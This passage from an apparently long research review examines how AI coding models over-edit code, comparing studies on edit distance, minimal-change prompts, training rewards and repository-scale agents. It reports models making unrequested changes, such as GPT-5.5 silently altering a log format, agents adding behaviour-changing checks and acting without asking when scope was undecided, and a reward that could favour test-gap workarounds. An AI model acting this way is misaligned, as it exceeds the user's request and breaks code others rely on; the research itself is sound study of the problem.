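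For a small worked case, suppose that the `- 1` in the last line of `get_page` is the only planted bug. The body of the broken function has 24 tokens. Patch A removes two of them, the minus sign and the 1, so its distance is 2/24, or 0.083. Patch A is also the known fix, so its excess is zero. Patch B might have this body:

```python
if page < 0 or size < 1:
    raise ValueError
first, last = page_bounds(page, size, len(items))
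return items[first:last]
```

It adds 11 tokens for the input check, replaces four to change the names, and removes the same two tokens as patch A. That makes 17 changes. The longer version has 33 tokens, so the distance is 17/33, or about 0.515, and the excess is 0.515 − 0.083, or about 0.43.

This number agrees well with programmers' judgments. Three programmers with five to ten years of experience compared 100 pairs of patches without knowing which models wrote them. Both patches in each pair fixed the same program and passed its tests. Excluding ties, the majority found the patch with the lower excess easier to review in 94.8% of cases and more faithful to the original in 96.9%. Zhu and colleagues didn't ask which patch the programmers would rather have, and a programmer could find one patch easier to review but still want the other because it adds an input check.

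A patch can also have a high excess without being over-edited. An annotator reviewed 100 passing patches with high scores and found that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternative fixes, and four were unclear.

### What the unneeded edits do

To find out what models add, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label 530 passing patches with an excess of at least 0.5, written by five leading models. A patch could have several labels:

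| Type of edit | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Broad validation, checks or fallbacks | 64.2% |
| Solving the task again in a different way | 63.2% |
| Changing outputs or side effects | 34.7% |
| Extra features, such as more elaborate plots | 23.6% |
| Backup resources or hardcoded data | 3.2% |

Five models independently labelled a sample of patches. They agreed well on most of these types, but only moderately on changes to outputs or side effects, which are probably the most harmful type. In one task, GPT-5.5 had to repair a function that logs processor use, one record per line. Its patch wrote the measurements as a single array instead. The tests still passed, but any other program that read the log line by line would have stopped working.

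Models made the largest edits when the planted fault was in the bounds of a slice, as in the paging bug's `items[start:end - 1]`. They fixed such faults 87% of the time, but with a mean excess of 0.353. Difficulty therefore doesn't explain the rewriting. Zhu and colleagues suggest that models may take a small boundary error as a sign of missing checks or unsafe indexing, and so treat the surrounding code as unreliable.

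### Asking for a small edit

In the prompt test, models received the task description, the broken function and one of two requests. The plain request was "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." The other added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". Everything else was the same, including an instruction not to change the function's signature or documentation.

Zhu and colleagues ran both requests on 50 model settings, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately. The clause cut the mean excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and lowered it in every setting. It also raised the pass rate by 2.3 percentage points and reduced added complexity, a measure of extra branching and nesting, by 26.6%. These are some of the results without extended reasoning:

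| Model | Excess, plain request | Excess, with clause | Pass rate, plain request | Pass rate, with clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.070 | 0.056 | 91.8% | 93.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.129 | 0.082 | 86.0% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.275 | 0.210 | 77.5% | 77.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.299 | 0.157 | 80.8% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.327 | 0.285 | 77.0% | 78.2% |

The clause nearly halved GPT-5.5's excess, which shows that the model could make much smaller edits than it did by default. But GPT-5.5 with the clause still had more than twice the excess of Claude Opus 4.7 without it. Differences in training between the two models affected the excess more than the clause did.

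Every OpenAI model in the test had a higher mean excess on the plain request than every Claude model, even though OpenAI's Model Spec has the more explicit rule against unrequested changes. This suggests that the wording of a published document is a poor guide to how much a model will edit. It doesn't show that the rule is useless, since the rule mainly concerns transformations and the companies' models differ in many other ways. The results don't cover newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

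The plain request may also exaggerate how much models over-edit by default, because it asks them to "fix and complete" a function that is already complete. A model could read "complete" as a request to add something. Both versions contain the word, so comparing them is still a fair test of the clause's effect.

Chai, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, offer a likely reason why asking for fewer changes makes more repairs succeed. They inspected patches that failed the tests despite containing some correct edits. In 39% of these, the model had fixed every planted bug but broken something else. A model that leaves working code alone has fewer chances to do this.

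### How much the wording matters

Zhu and colleagues also tried other instructions on Qwen3-14B, a small open model:

| Instruction | Excess | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.123 | 79.0% |
| Keep as much of the original code as possible | 0.074 | 80.3% |
| Locate the bug, then fix it | 0.050 | 81.3% |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 0.035 | 80.8% |
| Change at most three lines | 0.024 | 79.3% |

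The stricter instructions worked best, but this test favours them. No known fix changes more than two lines, so a three-line limit never rules out the right answer.

The other studies give a less consistent picture of prompting. Chai and colleagues also planted bugs, but they had language models write them. They measured *precision*, roughly the share of a patch's changed lines that the repair needed. Their standard prompt asked for minimal edits and prohibited reformatting, new comments and writing a new solution. Without these restrictions, precision fell sharply for every model they tried, by 40 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even with them, GPT-5.1-Codex had a precision of only 40%, though it passed the tests 76% of the time. The benchmark lowers scores somewhat by leaving out problems that nearly all the models solved perfectly, but GPT-5.1-Codex's precision was only 50% on the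 full set.

Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, found that asking a model for minimal changes could make its repairs less likely to be correct. They measured how often a repair both passed the tests and changed no more lines than the known fix. On bugs in Verilog, a language for describing hardware, the request raised this share from 2% to 22% for GPT-4 but lowered its pass rate from 70% to 56%. In Python, the request made a 3-billion-parameter model slightly worse on both measures.

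In *PAFT*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) added "with the minimal change" to requests to repair real Java bugs. With the added phrase, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fixed 8.3% of the bugs, up from 5.8%, but the average size of its successful edits rose slightly. Each average covers only the bugs the model fixed with that prompt, so larger edits for harder bugs in the second group could be hiding a reduction in edit size on the others.

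The clause seems to work well on capable recent models and unreliably on older or smaller ones. Its effect may depend on how well a model follows instructions in general. The clause also helped open models with 14 to 480 billion parameters in the tests by Zhu and colleagues, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

### Reasoning and size

More reasoning doesn't reliably make edits smaller. With extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4's excess on the plain request fell from 0.151 to 0.114, while GPT-5.4's rose from 0.327 to 0.395. GPT-5.5's hardly changed, although its patches became more complex. A model could use the extra reasoning to locate the bug, which would make the edit smaller, or to imagine more inputs that might cause errors, which would make it larger.

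Larger models are better at fixing bugs, but their fixes aren't always smaller. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family (0.5 to 32 billion parameters), the pass rate generally rose with size, but the excess went up again between the two largest models, from 0.108 to 0.127. The smallest models can look misleadingly restrained because the measure covers only passing patches and these models pass only a few tasks.

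Extra attempts don't seem to make patches more precise either. Chai and colleagues gave models up to three attempts, with or without the tests and error messages. More repairs passed, but precision mostly stayed the same or fell, and models often responded to a failed test by rewriting more code. Even Claude Code reached only about 50% precision.

### The reward for small edits

In the training experiment, Zhu and colleagues planted between one and ten bugs in each of 4,141 programs and trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, to repair them. For reinforcement learning, the reward was:

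> r = 0.1 − e if the patch passes the tests
>
> r = −0.2 if it fails or isn't valid code

A passing patch therefore scores below a failure when 0.1 − *e* is less than −0.2, which happens whenever *e* is above 0.3. Using the figures from the worked case:

| Attempt | Excess | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 0 | 0.10 |
| Passing patch with a moderate rewrite | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Patch that fails the tests | – | −0.20 |
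| Patch B | 0.43 | −0.33 |

So patch B, which works on the tested page, scores worse than a patch that doesn't fix the bug. Few users would rank them that way. The ranking does limited harm here because every task has a small fix. If the model could repair a bug only with a large rewrite, this reward would train it to prefer a patch that doesn't fix the bug.

Ke and colleagues designed a gentler reward, in which a failed repair scores 0 and a passing one scores 1 minus a small penalty. The penalty depends on the edit's size relative to the model's other passing attempts at the same bug. In their main Python setting it can't exceed 0.05, so patch B would still score at least 0.95. Even such a small difference can affect training, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within a group. If all the attempts pass, their rewards differ only because of edit size.

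The reward also applied the penalty only when enough of the attempts at a bug succeeded, to avoid discouraging correct repairs. This precaution mattered little, since applying the penalty to every passing repair gave nearly the same results. Both rewards produced much smaller edits, so a developer doesn't need to rank a large working patch below a broken one to get small edits.

### Which training methods carry over to new bugs

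Zhu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with three other methods: supervised fine-tuning on the known fixes, supervised fine-tuning on the model's own three smallest passing repairs out of eight, and preference training that favoured the smallest passing repair over the largest. They tested each trained model on the kinds of bug it had seen in training and on 20 new kinds, such as swapping `any` with `all`.

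| Method | Pass rate, familiar bugs | Pass rate, new bugs | Excess, new bugs | General coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on known fixes | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Fine-tuning on own small repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Preference training | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

The general coding score comes from LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, on which the untrained model scored 32.6%.

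Fine-tuning on known fixes gave excellent results on the kinds of bugs used in training, but most of its repairs failed on new kinds. The model had apparently learned to undo particular kinds of planted fault, and it also lost almost half of its general coding score. Its excess on new bugs was tiny, but that figure counts only the repairs that worked. Reinforcement learning had about the same pass rate on new bugs as preference training, with roughly half the excess, and was the only method that didn't lower the general coding score.

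Reinforcement learning's advantage over preference training is less clear in a rerun with exactly one bug per program. The untrained model passed 74.5% of tasks with an excess of 0.089, and reinforcement learning reached 75.3% and 0.024. Preference training made even smaller edits, with an excess of 0.013, but passed only 64.0%. Reinforcement learning still looks like the better compromise, but a developer who cared only about small patches might choose preference training.

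Supervised fine-tuning can teach models to make smaller edits. Yang and colleagues used a method called PAFT to fine-tune models on 1,535 pairs of broken and repaired programs from a programming-tutor dataset. PAFT gives double weight to the tokens of the repair that also appear in the broken code, which strengthens the training signal to copy what should stay. On real Java bugs, adding this weighting raised one model's pass rate from 8.3% to 10.1% and cut the average edit from 111 characters to 81. Fine-tuning on the same data without the weighting also made that model's edits smaller, and didn't lower its pass rate. The collapse that Zhu and colleagues saw may therefore come from training on a narrow set of artificial bugs, although the two experiments also differ in their models and training setups.

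### Rewarding correctness alone

When Zhu and colleagues rewarded the 4-billion-parameter model only for passing the tests, its excess on new bugs was 0.189. With the edit penalty, it was 0.050. The penalised model also passed slightly more tasks, 78.2% against 73.5%, so the penalty did not reduce correctness on these bugs.

Does training for correctness alone make a model edit more, or does it just leave an existing habit in place? Ke and colleagues tracked edit size during this kind of training and saw it rise as repairs became more accurate. These are their results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. A "precise" repair passes the tests and changes no more lines than the known fix:

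| Training | Python: passes | Python: precise | Verilog: passes | Verilog: precise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Correctness and small edits | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

In Verilog, correctness-only training made the model better at fixing bugs but far worse at leaving other code alone. This is a concern for commercial models because passing tests is a convenient reward for coding. Companies also train models in many other ways, so these small experiments can't show how much of GPT-5.5's over-editing comes from correctness-only training.

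When Zhu and colleagues penalised added complexity as well as edits, the excess rose to 0.151 and the patches became more complex than with the edit penalty alone. They think the complexity measure is too coarse for such small repairs. A reward for small edits with no term for correctness still achieved a pass rate of 77.5%, but only because the planted bugs make the smallest fix and the correct fix almost the same.

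### Small adapters and real Java bugs

Zhu and colleagues also froze the model's original weights and trained an *adapter*, a small set of added weights whose capacity depends on its *rank*. The excess on new bugs fell from 0.166 at rank 1 to 0.051 at rank 64, almost the same as when they trained the whole model. The pass rate stopped improving by rank 16. They conclude that minimal editing is mostly a preference, which a model can learn without acquiring new coding skills. The prompt test supports this, since a model that makes smaller edits when asked must already be able to make them.

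The preference learned from planted Python bugs carried over to bugs that programmers had accidentally made in Java projects. On single-method bugs from the Defects4J collection, training reduced the 4-billion-parameter model's excess from 0.114 to 0.060 and a 14-billion-parameter version's from 0.105 to 0.074. Pass rates hardly changed, but they were low to begin with, at about 7% and 15%. The edit sizes therefore describe only the few bugs these models could fix, which were probably the easier ones.

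Ke and colleagues found a similar transfer between Python and Verilog. When they trained a model on Python with correctness as the only reward, its pass rate on Verilog fell from 57% to 49%. With the edit penalty, correctness stayed stable and precise repairs increased. Learning to leave code alone seems to generalise better than learning to fix one kind of bug. None of these experiments covers work across whole repositories, where an agent chooses which files to open and change.

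### What the experiments say about written norms

These results settle some of the easier questions by showing that the models are capable of restraint and that instructions in the prompt bring out part of it. Training with a measured penalty can also teach restraint, and the comparison between rewards is good evidence for this because only the reward differed.

But that reward didn't include a written principle, so the training experiment doesn't show that a sentence in a specification or rubric would have the same effect. It shows how well training can work when the measurement is nearly ideal, and a judge working from a written sentence may measure less accurately.

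The missing test would be fairly easy to add. Researchers could train another copy of the same model with a judge's verdict on scope in place of *e*, then compare its edits on new bugs with those of the copies trained on the formula and on correctness alone. Zhu and colleagues trained for 100 steps in about three hours on eight graphics processors, so a university group could afford the test even with the added cost of a judge.

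A written criterion might even do better than the formula on cases like patch C, because a judge can consider the user's goal, while the formula uses only the planted fix.

### Why edit distance needs a known fix

Ordinary requests don't come with a known fix, and without one, raw edit distance can't distinguish a large necessary repair from a small repair with unnecessary additions. For real bugs, researchers can use the change a programmer eventually made, but other fixes may also be acceptable. Ke and colleagues don't need a known fix during training because they compare a model's passing attempts with each other. Their reward could therefore work on any code with tests, though they still need a known fix to evaluate the result.

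A reward that compares the size of a patch with that of a known fix can still favour a workaround. Suppose someone plants both bugs in the paging program, so that patch C is the known fix, and the tests cover every page. The bodies of the two broken functions contain 45 tokens in total. Patch C removes four of them, while the workaround, `return items[start:start + size]`, replaces three, so its excess is −1/45, or about −0.02. Under the reward used by Zhu and colleagues, the workaround would score 0.12 and patch C 0.10. Training would therefore slightly favour the workaround, even though it leaves the helper faulty.

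When the model fine-tuned on known fixes correctly repaired a new bug, its repair was shorter than the known fix 21% of the time. Some of these shorter repairs may be good, while others may exploit a gap in the tests.

The opposite error happens when the reference code has a bug that nobody planted. Chai and colleagues examined patches that fixed every planted bug but lost precision for other edits, and found that 1.9% lost it for repairing a real fault in the original solution. Patch C would lose precision in the same way if only the bug in `get_page` had been planted and the helper's error had been in the original solution.

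Researchers also disagree about how to measure the size of a change. Ke and colleagues count lines, because programmers review changes line by line. Yang and colleagues count characters, and their own study gives some support for this. Three annotators chose the more reasonable of two patches for each of 50 Java bugs, and their choices agreed better with character distance (0.65 to 0.87 beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) than with the number of changed lines (0.36 to 0.51). But the annotators were told to prefer patches without unnecessary modifications, so the study compares ways of measuring that norm and doesn't test whether people hold it.

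### Why edit distance misses style

None of these measures does much to measure whether a patch follows "preserve existing style". Zhu and colleagues remove comments and formatting before they compare two versions, and the Verilog and Java studies do the same. That is sensible for measuring changes to the program itself, but a patch could rewrite every comment in a function and still have an excess of zero. The score would be the same whether or not a model followed Claude Code's instruction to match the surrounding comment density.

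Naming and idiom affect the distance only through the number of tokens that change. Replacing a clear name with a confusing one adds exactly as much distance as the reverse. If a repair to the paging program needs a new variable, the repair gets the same score whether the model names it `page_end` or `pageEnd`, though only `page_end` follows the existing code's convention.

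## Whether the norm holds in repository-scale agent work

Repository-scale tasks rarely have a known smallest fix to compare a patch with. Two correct patches can solve the problem in different files, and a fix may also need a related change in a file the user has never opened. A coding agent may add tests and documentation that the user didn't request but might welcome. A long patch is therefore weak evidence of over-editing, and researchers need another way to decide which parts the task called for.

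### Removing one block at a time

Goel and colleagues at Microsoft break finished patches into parts. They collected 7,660 successful patches that 18 models had written in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. Of these, 6,728 were for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. The other 932 were for DeepSWE, which has 113 longer tasks in five programming languages, mostly requests for new features.

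They divide each patch into blocks. A block is a run of changed lines in one file, and two changes with at most one unchanged line between them count as the same block. They undo one block, leave the rest of the patch in place and run the task's tests again. If a test now fails, the block is needed. The *necessity precision* of a patch is:

> necessity precision = needed blocks / all blocks

Their main figure covers only blocks of code. SWE-bench restores the original test files before grading, so an agent's own tests can't affect the result. The researchers count those tests separately.

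Suppose the paging program is part of a web application, and an agent's patch has four blocks of code in three files. The task's tests check only the first page.

| Block | Tests without it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `end - 1` becomes `end` in `get_page` | Fail | Needed |
| `total - 1` becomes `total` in `page_bounds` | Pass | Unneeded |
| New check on `size` where the application reads web requests | Pass | Unneeded |
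| Renamed variable in the code that displays the list | Pass | Unneeded |

The necessity precision is 1/4, or 0.25. If the tests also checked the last page, the helper fix would count as needed and the precision would be 0.5.

Patch B, which adds an input check and new names inside `get_page`, would get a perfect score. All its changes are next to the real fix, so they form a single block, and undoing that block brings the bug back. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that blocks mixing needed and unneeded edits can mislead. Their method is good at finding unneeded edits elsewhere in a repository, but it can miss a rewrite of the function that contained the bug, the kind of edit the single-function tests measured.

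A patch with only one block of code also scores 1 automatically, and half of the human patches have only one block. On patches with several blocks, the average scores are much lower, at 0.73 for the programmers who originally fixed the bugs and about 0.75 for the agents.

### Longer patches, mostly because of tests

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the programmers did. That comparison is somewhat unfair because it counts the programmers' source code but not the tests they wrote for the same fix. Outside test files, the ratio was 1.09, and for code alone it was 0.86. On the typical task, agents and programmers changed the same number of lines of code.

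Goel and colleagues classify extra edits by type, counting all test edits and any other edited block that wasn't needed to pass the tests. On SWE-bench Verified, 61% of the extra edits were to tests, 21% to code, 13% to documentation, and 5% to comments or formatting. On DeepSWE, 58% were to code and only 26% to tests, so extra edits may be less benign on larger jobs.

An unrequested test is over-editing if "Make only the changes requested" is read literally, but many teams consider a bug fix incomplete without a test. The agents' tests also caught 68% of the 1,962 small artificial bugs that the researchers put into the patched code, compared with 46% for the existing tests in the same files.

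Models differ widely in how often they edit test files, even when they come from the same company. GPT-6 Astra edited test files in all 400 of its patches, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 45 of 367. The share rose from 43% for Claude Opus 5 to 93% for its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, but fell from 51% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 12% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. All of these models ran in the same agent. Anthropic probably had no settled view of whether a bug fix should come with tests, since its Opus and Sonnet models moved in opposite directions.

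On code, the agents did slightly better than the programmers, with an average necessity precision of 0.887 against 0.864. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than the programmers, and four showed no clear difference. The other three, all versions of Google's Gemini Flash, left significantly more. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 solved about the same share of tasks, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded blocks of code per task and Claude 0.34. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models scored in much the same range, whereas in the single-function tests every OpenAI model edited more than every Claude model. This doesn't show that the earlier gap has closed, because although the models in this study are mostly newer, the measure also misses unneeded edits in the same block as the fix.

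Models that solved more tasks did not leave less unneeded code. On SWE-bench Verified, success rate and necessity precision were almost unrelated. On DeepSWE, the models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code (the correlation between success rate and necessity precision was −0.59). Adjusting for which tasks each model solved made little difference.

### Why the comparison with programmers reverses

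The task's tests miss a lot. Judged by the tests alone, 33% of the blocks in the programmers' own patches were unneeded, and few maintainers would agree with that. Goel and colleagues therefore added a stricter check. For each block that could be removed without making the tests fail, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote short scripts that call the changed code. The researchers ran these scripts on the full patch, the patch without the block, and the programmers' version. A block now counted as needed if the tests failed without it or if the programmers' version behaved like the full patch.

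In the paging example, a script might request the last page. The full patch returns two items, and the patch without the helper fix returns one. If the programmers' version also returns two, the helper fix now counts as needed. Another script might request a page size of zero. The agent's new check stops the request with an error, while the programmers' version returns an empty list, so the check still counts as unneeded. So does the new variable name, because it doesn't affect the output.

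Under the stricter check, the programmers came out ahead:

| A block is needed if | Programmers | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| the tests fail without it | 0.864 | 0.887 |
| the tests fail, or the programmers' version behaves like the full patch | 0.970 | 0.925 |
| the tests fail, or any behaviour changes | 0.970 | 0.978 |

Part of the reversal reflects a real difference. Of the agents' blocks that were not needed to pass the tests, 45% changed behaviour in a way that the programmers' version did not. The unrequested size check is one example.

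But the second rule also favours the programmers, because it compares their patches with themselves. If the scripts detect any effect from a block in a programmer's patch, the programmer's version will show the same effect, so the block counts as needed. An agent's block counts as needed only if its effect matches what the programmer chose to do. The rule counted 84% of the programmers' doubtful blocks as needed and 35% of the agents'. If the programmer had left the paging helper faulty, the agent's fix to it would count as unneeded, even though it makes the last page complete.

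The third rule treats agents and programmers alike, and the agents are again slightly ahead. But the rule is useless for judging scope because it accepts any addition that does something. So whether agents over-edit more than programmers depends on who decides which behaviour was wanted. Goel and colleagues prepared 80 blocks for people to label as required or as over-editing, but they don't have the labels yet. For now, the ranking of models is more informative than the comparison with programmers.

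### Trying to remove the extra code

Goel and colleagues traced each unneeded block of code to the step in which the agent wrote it, and found that few were left over from debugging. Steps for exploring, reproducing or probing the bug produced only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded blocks, so cleaning up debugging code before finishing would remove little of the excess. Agents wrote 83% of the blocks while making what they presented as the fix, and most of the rest while revising it. Among the unneeded blocks that the researchers could check with scripts, 89% changed what the program does, for example by raising or suppressing an error on inputs close to those in the bug report.

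Cutting off each agent's work at the point where its own tests first passed raised necessity precision only from 0.700 to 0.710.

They then tried two ways of removing code from finished patches. In a *self-audit*, they showed a model its own patch (or, for a few models, a patch from a closely related model) and asked it to justify every block and drop any it couldn't justify. In *test-based pruning*, a program undid each block in turn and left it out if the agent's own tests and the repository's existing tests still passed.

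| Method | Unneeded code found | Removed code that was unneeded | Patches that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | 36% | 66% | 98% |
| Test-based pruning | 67% | 46% | 89% |

Pruning could run on only 2,495 of the patches, because many agents left no tests that the program could run separately, so the rows cover different sets of patches. Still, pruning was clearly riskier. More than half of what it removed was needed, and about one patch in nine stopped working. If no test covered the last page, pruning would delete the paging helper's fix. An agent's tests can also keep pruning from removing unrequested code. If the agent had written a test for an error at size zero, the unrequested check would stay.

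The self-audit is more relevant to written norms because it directly tests whether a model can tell which changes the task required. The models could to some extent, dropping 40.5% of the doubtful blocks whose behaviour the programmers' version didn't share and only 14.7% of those whose behaviour it did. But they still kept most of the unneeded code. An instruction to avoid unrequested changes can't do much about changes that the model treats as part of the request. About two thirds of the unneeded code would probably also survive in training data made by self-critique.

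### Do prompts for minimal change work on whole repositories?

Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *Refine After Generation*, compared 28 repair systems from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as it stood in November 2025. Every system's successful patches were larger on average than the human ones, and the median system's contained 122% more changed lines. The researchers then sorted the systems by whether their prompts asked for small changes:

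| Instruction to keep changes small | Average excess in changed lines |
|---|---|
| Explicit | +209% |
| Implicit | +50% |
| None | +191% |

Explicitly asking for small patches appears not to help at all, which is surprising because one preservation clause reduced the excess in all 50 settings of the single-function tests. The most likely reason is that the studies make different comparisons. Zhu and colleagues gave the same model the same bug with and without the clause, while Luo and colleagues compared 28 systems that differ in their models, tools and procedures. Someone whose system over-edits has a good reason to add the instruction, so the systems that over-edit most may be the ones that have it. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis shows association and not causation, but they still conclude that asking for small patches barely affects their size, which this comparison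 can't establish.

There are also reasons to expect a real difference. In a ten-line function with one wrong symbol, "keep as much of the original code as possible" leaves little room for interpretation. In a repository, the agent first has to work out how far the problem extends, and the instruction doesn't help with that. Agents also get test results, which may lead them to add more code. Systems that repeatedly revised their patches exceeded the human patches by 406%, compared with 96% for those that didn't, although this too is only an association.

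The findings of the two repository studies differ somewhat on what makes patches long. For half of the systems that Luo and colleagues examined, seven or fewer successful patches included test edits or bug-reproduction scripts, so tests can't explain the typical excess there. Most of the systems used older models, which may have written more unnecessary code. The studies also calculate the ratio differently. Luo and colleagues average the ratios for individual tasks, so a 20-line patch counts as 900% too large if the programmer changed two lines. Goel and colleagues calculate their 0.86 for code from total line counts across all tasks, which gives small fixes much less influence.

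A prompt can make a finished patch smaller. Luo and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 patches from four systems and asked for more concise versions. For OpenHands, the excess fell from 127% to 8%, but the number of solved tasks also fell, from 359 to 330. The other three systems lost 30 to 44 solved tasks each. When shortening the patches, the model sometimes removed code that the fix depended on.

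Luo and colleagues also trained a 27-billion-parameter model, RECAP, to do this job. Another model inflated concise human patches with the kinds of additions agents make, and RECAP learned to recover the originals. Before refinement, the four systems solved 325 tasks on average. Refinement by the untrained model reduced this to 293. Supervised fine-tuning reduced it further, to 276, because the model learned to cut too much, even though some of its training examples showed a concise patch left unchanged. Preference training then raised the average to 332, and the excess ended at 4%, down from 242%.

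This is good evidence that training can produce smaller patches at repository scale without reducing the number of working fixes overall. But RECAP broke 19 to 28 working patches per system and repaired 23 to 43 that had failed, so it partly acts as a second attempt at the bug as well as deleting extras. It also learned from pairs of patches, without a written norm that could be applied at different strengths.

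The direct test would be to run one agent on the same repository tasks with and without a scope clause. Before their main experiments, Goel and colleagues registered a prediction that preservation prompts would reduce unneeded code in the fix itself, but they never tested it.

### Reading scope from a ticket

A good test should also include tasks where the wider change is the correct one. One small evaluation did this with a single invented codebase. Two queues, one for returned goods and one for the warehouse, shared a function that interprets priority labels. The evaluation used three versions of a ticket to add a new "expedite" priority.

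In the local version, the ticket and a nearby policy document restricted the new priority to returns, so the agent should change only the returns code. In the shared version, they approved it for the whole platform, so the agent should change the shared function. In the undecided version, nothing in the repository settled where the priority applied, and the evaluation required the agent to ask and then stop. Every prompt in the rounds that included this version told the agent to use a clarification tool if a serious ambiguity prevented a defensible choice.

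When the ticket stated the scope, the agents got it right in all 18 runs, including the nine that required the wider change, so they were evidently not just choosing the smallest edit. When the ticket left the scope undecided, they asked about it in five of nine runs. In the other four they changed the code without asking, twice for returns only and twice for both queues. All four patches passed every available test, because no test could check which scope the code's owner wanted.

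The numbers are tiny, and the three setups differed in model, tools and permissions, so the results can't rank the models. They do suggest that agents use written evidence about scope when it exists. But a background standard is usually settled but unwritten, something a careful newcomer could infer from the code, such as whether other functions already compensate for the fault in `page_bounds`. The evaluation had no ticket that tested this kind of inference, which patch C depends on.

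### The clauses that vendors still supply

Both companies have put scope norms in their prompts as well as in their published documents. In earlier prompts for its Codex agent, OpenAI told the model to keep changes minimal, focused on the task and consistent with the existing style. It also told the model to fix root causes and ignore unrelated bugs. The first of these instructions favours patch C and the second favours patch A, so the model has to choose between them, as it does under the Model Spec.

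Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to create extra files, add unnecessary abstractions and build in flexibility that nobody requested. It offers developers who see this the clause "Only make changes that are directly requested or clearly necessary." This is better than "make only the changes requested", because "clearly necessary" allows changes that must accompany the requested ones. The rest of the instruction block rules out cleaning up code around a bug fix, adding comments or type annotations to code Claude didn't change, and handling errors that can't occur.

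That wording rules out the new names in patch B. The input check is harder to judge, because Anthropic's block still allows checks on data from users. If `page` and `size` come straight from a web address, a model could reasonably keep the check. The model therefore has to know where the values come from to apply even this unusually detailed clause.

OpenAI's latest advice on scope is mixed. *Using GPT-6* says GPT-6 Astra excels at "respecting task boundaries", but also supplies a prompt to stop it from writing unnecessary tests for small changes. *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to specify "how narrowly to scope a change". Its sample prompt asks the model to reuse existing logic, preserve behaviour that other code relies on, and skip new tests unless the user requests them, the repository requires them or they would catch a specific regression. The same sample begins by telling the model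 to be thorough "above all". Another sample, for editing prose, asks the model to preserve the author's content and wording.

In September 2026, Provencher's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* advised Codex users to review the instructions that had built up in their projects, because strong language that once stopped a model from acting without permission may now make GPT-6 Astra stop where the user would want it to continue. Guidance that helps a smaller model such as GPT-6 Luna may also constrain Astra too much. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, reported similar advice for Claude in July 2026, saying that long lists of things not to do can make the newest models' results worse. Much of Anthropic's clause against over-engineering is such a list.

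When a company names a model, describes its habit and offers a sentence to counter it, that is fairly good evidence that training left the model with a default many customers dislike. The clause for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 is evidence of this kind, and so is OpenAI's sentence about tests, since the company says its GPT-6.2 samples address behaviour it has observed in GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol.

It is weaker evidence about newer models. Anthropic advises developers to treat a technique that names a model as measured on that model, and to recheck it before using it on another. Old clauses also stay in place because nobody has tested removing them, or because one project file has to serve several models. Some clauses would remain useful even if training worked perfectly, because no single default suits both a team that requires a test with every fix and a team that forbids unrequested files.

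The measured behaviour, particularly the large swings in test writing between successive Claude models, is better evidence that the default is unsettled. The amount of unneeded code seems to depend more on the model than on the product around it. Goel and colleagues compared patches from the same models on the same tasks in Copilot CLI and in other agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, and found that average necessity precision never differed by more than 0.016. These products have their own system prompts, so the result suggests that much of this behaviour comes from training. It can't show that scope clauses are useless, because the prompts may all contain similar ones.

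## What is lost when a background standard is put into words

A programmer who knows the paging project well could probably tell whether its owner would want patch C. But if asked for the rule behind that judgment, the programmer might say "make only the changes requested", which isn't enough to determine whether the owner would want the patch.

Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't cover every situation that could arise. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield have compared the goals people give AI systems to such contracts. A worker who agrees to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase, although the contract doesn't mention vases, because custom and common sense supply the missing term. Custom and common sense also supply what a request to fix `get_page` leaves out. Writing down an unstated norm fills a gap in the request, but the new sentence has gaps too.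 It leaves out the exceptions people would accept, its main terms have several meanings, and it has no stated weight against other aims. A model may also apply it where nobody meant it to apply.

### Exceptions people would accept

Someone who asks for a fix to the paging code may not mind new variable names if the file is an hour-old draft that nobody else has read. The day before a release, the same person might object to a single unneeded line. The rule "Make only the changes requested" doesn't distinguish between these situations. OpenAI's authority levels determine whether a hint is enough to waive a rule or the user must waive it explicitly, but they don't list the circumstances that should count.

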